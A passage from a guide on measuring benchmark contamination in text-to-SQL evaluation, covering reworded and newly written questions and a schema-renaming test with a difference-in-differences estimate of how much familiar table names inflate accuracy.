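3. **Reword the questions.** Have people confirm that each version has the same meaning and reveals nothing from the reference query. Reword questions about new databases too.
4. **Write new questions about new databases.** This comes closest to measuring what the model would score without contamination, but it costs the most, and matching the benchmark's difficulty is hard.

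The renaming test answers the question about the schema most directly. It should include new databases, because even good replacement names may be less natural than the originals. If $a$ is SQL accuracy with the original names and $a'$ is accuracy with the new ones, the estimated benefit of familiar names is

$$(a_{\text{benchmark}} - a'_{\text{benchmark}}) - (a_{\text{new}} - a'_{\text{new}}).$$

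Suppose renaming lowers a model's accuracy from 80 to 70 percent on the benchmark and from 75 to 69 percent on the new databases. The estimated inflation is 10 − 6 = 4 points. The tester should find the margin of error by resampling whole databases, as in the masked-name test.

ATD is worth adding only if renaming reveals a benefit. It can then help show whether the model was remembering how the tables join.
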